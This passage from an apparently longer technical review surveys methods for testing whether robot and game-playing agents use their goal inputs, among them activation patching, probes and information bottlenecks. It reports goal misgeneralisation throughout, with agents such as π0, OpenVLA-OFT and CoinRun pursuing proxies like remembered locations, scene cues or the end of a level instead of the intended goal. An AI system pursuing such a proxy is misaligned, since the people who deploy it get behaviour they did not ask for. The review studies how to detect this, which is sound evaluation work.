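estimated effect = (saved activation − second activation) · gradient of M

The gradient comes from the second run, and the estimate assumes that M changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the goal sets an activation x to +1 for right and −1 for left, and the agent turns right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−5x)). Changing x from −1 to +1 raises that probability by 0.99, but the gradient at −1 is only 0.033, so attribution patching estimates an increase of 0.07. The Jacobian measure used by Zhou and colleagues has the same weakness.

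In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) applied both methods to the parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that generate movements. They took 10,000 time steps from demonstrations of ten long LIBERO tasks and altered the instructions in five ways: substituting a synonym, a more general word (such as "fruit" for "apple"), the opposite direction, or an object found in no LIBERO scene, or leaving the instruction empty. M was the network's error in predicting the demonstrated movement.

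When measured by attribution patching, reversed directions had the largest effects in the early layers of both models. An empty instruction also had a strong effect, especially in GR00T's later layers. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect, and in GR00T it had almost the same effect as using a synonym.

Part of this ranking may come from the choice of tasks. Wulff and Cangelosi tested each alteration only on instructions it applied to, so the results for directions cover only tasks that mention a direction. People usually write "the left plate" when there is another plate, so the robot needs the instruction to choose between them. Reversing the direction also usually gives the robot another goal it can carry out, while naming an absent object does not.

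Attribution patching, a shortcut for activation patching, closely matched its results in GR00T (correlation 0.946) but not in π0.5 (0.089). For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. The layer-by-layer estimates for π0.5 are therefore weak evidence without activation patching to confirm them.

Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that their experiments show whether and where language influences the action, not whether the model interprets it correctly. They scored every movement against the original demonstration, so a robot that correctly followed a reversed direction would also have a larger error.

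### Cutting the connections

Attention knockout removes a connection instead of replacing an activation. In a transformer, attention gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens, with weights that add up to 1. The tester picks a layer and blocks the action tokens from attending to a chosen source, such as the instruction, at that layer. The network rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, and the tester measures the change in the output.

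The rescaling makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for the image, 0.3 for the instruction and 0.1 for the arm's position. Blocking the image raises the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. If the agent then follows the instruction better, the cause could be the missing image, the extra weight on the instruction, or both.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* used knockout to find where visual cues displace the instruction. In its main experiment, the training data contained two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint. At test time, the researchers paired each instruction with the other task's viewpoint. When the viewpoints differed most, π0 and π0.5 never completed the instructed task. They attempted the task that matched the viewpoint in 99% and 100% of trials, respectively.

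To study this inside the network, the researchers recorded the final internal representation of the action. They compared it with its average for the instructed task and its average for the task that matched the viewpoint:

action margin = (distance to instructed task − distance to viewpoint's task) / distance between the two averages

A positive margin means the representation is closer to the viewpoint's task. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the robot took the shortcut, even though calculating the margin requires only the first frame of each recording.

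The researchers traced the shortcut to the early layers because blocking the image there moved the action representation away from the viewpoint's task. Some networks make a correction in later layers. In SmolVLA, a small VLA that took no shortcuts in this test, the correction came mainly from the instruction. In models more prone to shortcuts, the correction was weak or even went in the wrong direction.

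The researchers' remedy, task scrubbing, adds a classifier that tries to identify the task from the image features during training. The gradient from this classifier is reversed before it reaches the image-processing part, which learns to make the classifier fail. The image features keep changing as a result, and the instruction becomes the more stable guide to the task. The following results are averages over three training runs:

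| Model | Success with mismatched viewpoint, before → after | Shortcuts taken, before → after | Success with usual viewpoint, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

π0.5 is the exception. Scrubbing worked in two of its three runs, but in the third the robot still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. On a real robot, cup colour and background both matched the task in training. One version of SmolVLA went from no successes to 100% when those cues no longer matched the instruction, though this came from one training run per condition.

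These are large improvements, but the researchers chose the scrubbing strength partly by how well it worked on mismatched viewpoints in one run, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. They also tested only pairs of tasks, and scrubbing might not work as well on a robot with dozens of tasks.

### Attention weights

The share of a network's attention that goes to the goal is a poor guide to the goal's effect, though reading it from the attention weights would take much less computation. The task-scrubbing paper also tested a direct penalty on attention to the image. The penalty raised the instruction's share of influence on the internal action representation above 90% in every model tested, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of mismatched trials and π0.5 in 79%.

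Jiang and colleagues used a better measure than raw weights, one that also accounts for the size of each token's contribution. By this measure, instruction tokens made up 25.6% to 27.9% of the input to π0.5's actions on LIBERO. Yet the random sentences that ruined its success on the Goal suite lowered its success on the Long suite by only 15% of the original rate. On RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark, the instruction's share was only about 1.7%, but a random sentence still lowered success by about a third. Some of the instruction's influence may have reached the action through the image tokens, which this measure would count as visual input.

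An attention pattern can also seem to confirm a theory until someone compares it with a simpler explanation. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, described each goal in a maze by its distances from 256 landmarks. An agent could use these distances to plan a route by choosing the landmark with the smallest total distance from the agent to the landmark and from there to the goal.

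Two separately trained agents with attention over the landmarks were tested on 4,096 pairs of state and goal to see whether they attended to the landmark that gave the shortest route to the goal. That landmark received 1.59 and 1.43 times as much attention as chance would give it, but the landmark nearest the goal, which doesn't depend on the agent's position, received 2.52 and 1.85 times as much as chance. Routes through the most attended landmarks averaged 9.0 and 11.8 squares, compared with 5.4 for the best landmark and 11.3 for a random one. The agents were attending to the area around the goal, and the apparent route planning was probably a side effect.

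### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's recorded activations, without changing the network. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that fact, but the network may not use it. For example, after task scrubbing, probes could still identify the task from the image, even in models that had stopped taking the shortcut.

A probe can be accurate for trivial reasons. Jiang and colleagues used probes to recover the requested object from activations at the instruction's tokens, which included the object's name. The probes were nearly perfect both before and after the network was trained on the robot tasks, although other measurements showed that those activations had become organised more by scene and less by object.

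In an even clearer case, Sakib and colleagues found that a probe for the distance to the goal scored between 0.997 and 0.999 whether it was given raw coordinates, a random transformation of them or a learned representation. In a fixed maze, the goal's identity determines its distance from every other place, so a flexible enough probe can compute the distance from any input that identifies the goal.

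They then trained agents with different descriptions of the goal. In a large maze, success was 30.0% with exact distances and 31.9% with a random code that identified the goal's square but contained no distances. The agents apparently needed little more than the goal's identity. But adding a random code for the agent's own position raised success by about 40 percentage points. An agent can therefore have low success because it has trouble telling where it is, even if it knows where to go.

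Probes are more informative when the tester also intervenes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it moved through grid mazes written as text. Before the model began its written reasoning, a probe correctly classified about 70% to 76% of the squares as wall, open space, agent or goal. A simpler linear probe classified only 39% correctly on the mid-sized grids. The first probe's best guess for the goal was within two squares on average, even in the largest grids.

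The model's moves were optimal for the decoded map 82.5% of the time, but they were optimal for the real grid slightly more often, at about 87%. The match with the decoded map is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model steers by that map. Of the moves that were wrong for the real grid, 58% were right for the decoded map. Some of those matches would happen by chance, because two of the four directions are often equally good.

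Arghal and colleagues then used activation patching. They made pairs of grids by moving the agent or the goal to another square, and kept only pairs with no correct move in common, where the model had moved correctly on both grids. They copied activations from one grid's run into the other's, at the tokens for the grid and around the model's reasoning. Patching a single layer changed the action in 0 of 456 runs. Patching every layer at once did change the action when done at the grid's tokens or just before the answer. In a control where the same move was correct on both grids, the action stayed the same in all 144 runs.

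The pairs were selected because swapping the grid changed the model's move, so the model clearly used the information in these cases. The single-layer patches all failed to detect this, probably because the information was spread across layers. Finding no effect from patching one layer is therefore very weak evidence that an agent ignores its goal.

### Comparing the tests

| Test | Access needed | Cost for one state | Unit | Does it show that the agent uses its goal? |
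|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the goal | Inputs and actions | One run per goal | Share of actions changed, or bits | Yes |
| Erasing the goal | Inputs and actions | One extra run | Change in action or success | Partly, since the agent may react to an unfamiliar input |
| Activation patching | Reading and changing activations | Two runs, plus one per layer and position | Change in a chosen score | Yes if there is an effect, but a zero means little |
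| Attribution patching | Activations and gradients | Two runs and one gradient calculation | Estimated change in a score | Only if activation patching confirms it |
| Attention knockout | Changing attention | One run, plus one per layer and source | Change in a chosen score | Yes, for the route it blocks |
| Attention weights | Reading attention | One run | Share of attention | No |
| Probe | Reading activations | Many recorded runs and a classifier to train | Accuracy | No |
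| IBA on the goal input | Changing activations, and gradients | Hundreds of runs or more | Bits | Yes, if real goals confirm the result |

(The costs are for a single decision. Measuring success or seeing where a robot ends up takes a whole episode for each goal.)

### Whether IBA adds anything to a swap

IBA's most obvious attraction is its graded scale in bits, but swapping can provide one too. Swapping in every goal on the list measures how much information the agent's action carries about the goal, which is easier to interpret than IBA's count.

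IBA can also show how precisely an agent needs its goal, but when the goal consists of a few meaningful numbers, IBA is mostly a less direct way to find this out than changing the numbers themselves. For a robot arm with a target position, a tester could move the target one centimetre, then two, then five.

The case for IBA is stronger when the goal is long. Suppose an instruction mentions room 14 twice, and either mention is enough for the courier robot. Changing one mention at a time may have no effect, which would suggest neither matters. Testing every combination soon takes many runs, because an instruction of 20 words has 190 pairs of words and 1,140 groups of three. IBA adjusts the noise on all the words together, and if the robot needs the room number, IBA has to let at least one mention through. Inverse IBA should pick out both.

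However, a person who understands the instruction would change both numbers. The advantage is more convincing for goals with no obvious parts to change, such as a picture of how a table should look or a learned code of several hundred numbers. Swapping in another picture can show that the robot uses the picture, but the two pictures may differ in dozens of ways, so the swap may not show which differences matter.

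IBA takes far more compute than swapping the goal. With ten possible instructions, swapping takes ten runs per state. Fitting a bottleneck to all ten, with ten optimisation steps and ten noise draws per step, takes 1,000 runs with gradients, and repeating this for six values of β takes 6,000. This is easy for a maze agent, but it takes a lot of compute for a large VLA across hundreds of states. The tester also has to choose a layer and a noise distribution, and either choice can change the result.

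For the basic question of whether an agent reads its goal, IBA takes extra effort and adds nothing to what a good swap already shows. That effort is worthwhile only when the tester can't easily tell which part of the goal matters, and even then IBA's result is a hypothesis that needs another swap to test it. If IBA picks out one corner of a goal picture, the tester should change only that corner and see whether the robot behaves differently.

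## Why an agent can read its goal and still pursue another

Even a well-designed swap shows only that the goal input affects the action. The agent may still pursue something other than the goal it received, and an agent that ignores its goal input may do exactly what the user wants. Robots tested on LIBERO show all four combinations:

| | Pursues the intended goal | Pursues something else |
|---|---|---|
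| Reads its goal | π0.5 in the Goal suite's usual scene, where it completes whichever of the ten tasks the instruction names | π0 in a familiar scene with a new request, where it goes to the place the requested object occupied in training |
| Does not read its goal | OpenVLA-OFT in the Object suite's usual scenes, where it succeeds in 98.2% of trials without any instruction | OpenVLA-OFT in a familiar scene with a new request, where it goes to the object of the old task |

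OpenVLA-OFT moves from one cell to the other without a change to its weights, and its success rate on the usual tasks doesn't show that it ignores the instruction. A count of bits can miss the opposite problem, in which an agent reads the instruction but doesn't follow it, because π0 can score as high as a robot that does follow it.

### Six robots and two shortcuts

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues tested six VLAs on five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite. They recorded where the gripper first closed, whether or not the robot finished the task. When they switched the positions of the requested object and another one, π0.5 sometimes found the requested object. The other five models closed the gripper at the object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes, and never on the object.

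That result doesn't reveal what sent the arm to the old place. The scene could have reminded the robot of its usual task, or the instruction could have called up a remembered location, and both would lead to the same spot. The team therefore left the scene alone and requested a different object in it. They chose objects that had stood somewhere else in their own training tasks, so the arm now had three distinct places to go:

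| Model | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's old place | Requested object | Bits about the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 83.5% | 15% | 0% | 0.09 |
| π0.5 | 18% | 78.5% | 1% | 0.64 |
| π0-FAST | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% | 0.94 |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% | 1.00 |

(The last column is a calculation from their counts. It assumes that the usual request and the new one are equally likely, and that every model goes to the usual object when it gets the usual request, as π0 and π0.5 did in all 200 episodes. It covers only the place where the gripper first closes, and the rest of the movement could carry more information.)

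OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and, usually, SmolVLA take what the team calls the scene shortcut, in which the arm does the scene's usual task whatever the instruction. The three π models mostly take the instruction shortcut, in which the instruction selects a remembered place. π0 never touched the requested object, yet it scores 1 bit, the same as a robot that always closed its gripper on that object would.

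IBA on the instruction should give similar results. With the scene shortcut, the arm goes to the same place when noise replaces the words, so the optimisation can remove the whole signal. With the instruction shortcut, the arm needs the words to reach the right place, so IBA would have to let some of them through, probably including the object's name. For π0, a map that highlighted "soup" would mean only that the word selects a place, though it would look like good evidence that the robot was looking for soup.

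In π0.5, the instruction influences the arm through two routes. The route through image processing steers it towards the object's new position, and the direct route towards the old one. Both routes start from the same word embeddings, so adding noise there weakens both, and one can't tell from the number of bits which route moved the arm.

The team tested the direct route further in a task that asked for orange juice. They hid the instruction from the image-processing part and gave the movement-generating part an instruction for a different object. In all 50 episodes, the gripper first closed at that other object's training location. When the movement-generating part received no instruction either, the gripper still closed there first in 30 of 50 episodes. The gripper therefore already tended to close there without an instruction, and with the instruction it did so in every episode.

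### Whether the robot could have done better

The stricter definition by Shah and colleagues requires that the robot could have done the intended task, and there is now fairly direct evidence that π0.5 often could. This evidence comes from a remedy by Zhang and colleagues that needs no retraining and no information about the object's location. As the robot generates each movement, the remedy strengthens what the object's name contributes through the image and subtracts what the instruction contributes directly.

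Across all ten Object tasks with swapped objects, π0.5 first closed its gripper on the right object in 22.0% of episodes before the adjustment and 52.6% after it. Success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The original policy never reached the moved milk in 50 episodes, while the adjusted one reached it in 46. The weights were the same, so the original policy must already have had the skill to reach the milk.

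The remedy did not help π0.5 with barbecue sauce in these tasks. Attention from the words "BBQ sauce" did not favour the right bottle, which suggests that π0.5 was poor at finding it. The remedy also did little for π0, which reached the moved object in only 6 of 500 episodes. These failures may partly reflect a lack of capability, although one unsuccessful remedy can't prove that a skill is missing. π0 and π0.5 make much the same visible mistake, and measuring how many bits are attributed to the instruction wouldn't explain the difference between them.

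### Colour, shape and keys

The game-playing agents of Langosco and colleagues receive no instructions, but they show that when training leaves the goal open, the goal an agent pursues can depend heavily on details. In the second maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line was tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem), so it apparently followed colour more than shape.

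In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to find out why. They noticed that the game shrinks its picture before the agent sees it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew both objects to remove this difference, and the first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem.

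The better explanation is the way computers store colour. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, and the agent receives red, green and blue as three separate grids of numbers, so it can find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the green line over the yellow gem. These agents had probably just learned to look at the green grid, though they seemed to prefer shape. Across agents, the preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference between the yellow gem and the red line, so the choice of grid explains much, but not all, of the result.

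Within each comparison, the agents differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and their training levels. Among 512 agents that learned to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A tester who retrained an agent with a new seed would have to examine it again.

Brown and Young found the opposite tendency in their own mazes, where shape influenced agents' preferences more than colour did. They used different objects and pictures, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule about which feature an agent will pursue.

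The proxy can also be a step towards the goal. In a game called Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, shown in the corner of the screen.

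A language model can be distracted in a similar way. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B text mazes in which it needed a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal, and it solved them reliably. When they removed the door but left the key, the key still influenced the model's behaviour.

Even two parts of the same agent can learn different proxies. In CoinRun, the actor (the part that chooses actions) ran straight past the place that the critic valued most, even though the actor learns from the critic's estimates. Langosco and colleagues conclude that such differences could cause goal misgeneralisation even if the critic had learned the true values. This is a good reason for a test of goal reading to measure the policy's actions, since a bottleneck that preserved the critic's output would describe a different proxy from the one the agent follows.

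### What researchers found inside the agents

An earlier analysis of a CoinRun agent used attribution to show which objects raised the critic's estimate, and the coin appeared to be one of them. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) tested the same published agent in levels where the coin had been moved. The agent went to the end of the level and ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. The attribution may have been accurate for the training levels, but anyone who used it to predict that the agent would go after the coin in the new levels would have been wrong.

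They then made attribution maps for the altered levels, where the coin generally no longer received positive credit. One internal feature had clearly picked out coins in the training levels, but in the altered levels coins showed up in several features, mixed with things like buzzsaws and coloured ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive and found it clearer to plot the critic's estimate over an episode. The estimate rose far more as the agent approached the end wall than it did near the coin.

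Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the earlier analysis, agreed in a comment that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level. He had several objections to the maps, though:

- The agent had learned on the original version of CoinRun, while the altered levels came from a slightly different version. The pictures were therefore less familiar than the team had realised, quite apart from the coin.
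- The team had used the altered levels both to choose which internal features to display and to calculate their credit. The coin might still have received some credit through a feature that was too weak to be chosen.
- A drop in the coin's credit could mean that the early layers no longer detected it well, or that the later layers no longer gave it much weight.

The last objection also applies to a goal input. If a robot's bit count falls in a new building, the network may have stopped recognising the room number or stopped acting on it, and the two problems need different repairs. In their published paper, Langosco and colleagues used only the size of the attribution and ignored its sign, because buzzsaws, which kill the agent, sometimes appeared to raise the critic's estimate. A map made this way can't show whether the agent is seeking an object or avoiding it.

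Interventions inside the network gave a more definite answer for the maze mouse. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained with the cheese always in the 5×5 region at the top right. In about 5,000 test mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time, so "go to the corner" does not fully describe what it learned.

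The network has 128 channels at its halfway point, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze, and 11 of them tracked the cheese. Replacing the activity in those 11 with activity from a maze that had its cheese elsewhere changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision point in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, which suggests that other parts of the network tracked it too.

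The network therefore represented the cheese's location and used it, yet in many mazes the mouse still went to the corner. Although the cheese is part of the image the network sees, the pattern is the same as when an agent reads its goal and something else overrides it. The cheese's measured effect on the action, averaged over all the mazes, would be well above zero, but it would be little help in predicting what the mouse does in any particular maze.

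Some policies are simple enough to read directly. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree as the policy instead of a neural network. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the squares around the agent. In one MiniGrid task, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task every time, but its tree contained little more than two rules: keep an empty square on the left, and don't step into lava. The agent could reach the goal by following a wall and had not learned to look for it.

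When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with both in random positions, the new tree identified the goal and the agent walked into it. They present this as a case of detecting goal misgeneralisation. But an agent that gets stuck has arguably lost its capability, so this is a doubtful example under Langosco and colleagues' definition. It is a better example of finding a missing goal before any test has exposed it. The method works because the tree is the whole policy and is small enough to read, averaging about 50 nodes, whereas nobody can read a VLA this way.

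### Why a reading on familiar scenes does not carry over

Several goals can fit the same training data. Attribution on familiar scenes can rule out the goals that don't use the goal input, but it can't distinguish between those that do.

If door 12 has always been the second door on the left, a robot given the goal "12" could follow either of two rules: take the parcel to the door marked 12, or take it to the second door on the left. Both rules require the robot to read the 12, and until someone renumbers the doors, both produce the same movements, the same deliveries and the same measurement in bits. Running the test with more goals or less noise wouldn't distinguish them.

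An overridden goal is hard to detect for a different reason. The test may rarely or never include the situation that triggers the override. Suppose a courier robot follows the number on plain boxes but takes every blue box to room 12. The tester uses two equally likely rooms, on opposite sides of the fork, and tests every box with both. If 2% of the boxes are blue, the robot averages 0.98 bits at the fork, against 1 bit for a robot that always follows the number. If none are blue, both robots average 1 bit. In a new building where half the boxes are blue, a quarter of all boxes go to the wrong room. Reporting each state separately would expose the problem, but only if the test included a blue box.

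π0.5 shows how completely familiar scenes can hide a conflict of this kind. In a larger repeat of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues blocked one of the instruction's two routes at a time while every object stood in its usual place. The robot reached the right object in 249 of 250 episodes without the direct route, and in 213 of 250 without the route through the image. Either route was nearly enough by itself, so training had given the network little reason to prefer the one that still works after the object moves.

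Testers may also struggle to guess which cues to include. Dorn and colleagues found that an agent's choice of goal was often inexplicable. They tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment select the goal, and results from the maze mouse support this. Mini and colleagues predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese from three distances, including how far the cheese was from the decision point. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The surroundings clearly mattered, but predictions based on all three distances were still wrong in about one maze in six.

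What an agent pursues also depends on its earlier training. In Brown and Young's two-stage training, early preferences persisted even for features that the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned much less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences. Readings taken only on the last training task could easily miss these differences.

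Brown and Young instead predict the agent's preferences from its training history. They model the agent with a few hidden variables and simulate how reward would change them at each stage. Across 190 training sequences, some with distracting objects, the model predicted choices in unfamiliar mazes well, even for kinds of sequence it had not been fitted to. The mazes were small and the goal was one simple object, so it is far from clear that the approach would work for a robot trained on thousands of recordings. But the approach uses information that cannot be obtained by measuring the finished network on familiar scenes.

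### Are revealing environments enough?

An obvious objection to these measurements is that behaviour already reveals the fault. A tester who suspects that the robot goes by colour can put a parcel for room 14 in a blue box and see where the robot takes it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call environments like this distinguishing levels, because the true goal and the proxy require different behaviour there.

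To rule out incompetence, they also checked each agent's score on ordinary levels, then scored the agent on the distinguishing levels as if the proxy were the real goal. The agents that scored badly on the true goal tended to score well on the proxy, which is good evidence of goal misgeneralisation. This test didn't require access to the network or measuring information in bits.

The objection is correct when the tester knows which proxy to suspect. The behavioural test takes less work, and it shows where the agent goes, which a count of bits does not. It would catch π0's mistake in one trial, while π0's perfect score in bits would falsely reassure the tester.

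A tester often doesn't know which proxy to suspect. The SYMPOL paper makes a similar argument, that when nobody can read a policy, finding such a fault takes external methods or complex test cases. Its own test case was not very complex, since it only moved the goal to a different square of a grid. The argument is stronger for a robot in a cluttered kitchen, which might have learned to follow the colour of a cup, the camera angle or the background instead of the instruction. Testing each possible proxy separately could take a long time and still miss the right one.

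A goal input makes it much easier to separate the goal from the cues that usually accompany it. Changing the input from 12 to 14 while keeping the scene the same separates the number from every cue in the scene at once, including cues nobody has thought of. The CoinRun agent has no goal input, so someone had to think of moving the coin to separate it from the end of the level.

The two sides are therefore closer than they appear. A familiar scene with a swapped goal is a distinguishing level, and the tester can make one without knowing the proxy. The swap is most useful as a warning about an agent like OpenVLA-OFT in the Object suite, which looks almost perfect until someone changes the request.

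The warning fails if the agent reads its goal correctly in every situation the tester checks. In LIBERO's Goal suite, π0.5 follows its instructions as long as the objects are in their usual places. Zhang and colleagues moved the bowl, the cream cheese and the wine bottle to new positions and left the old places empty. π0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those that had moved 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those that had moved further. Swapping instructions in the original scene would not have revealed these failures.
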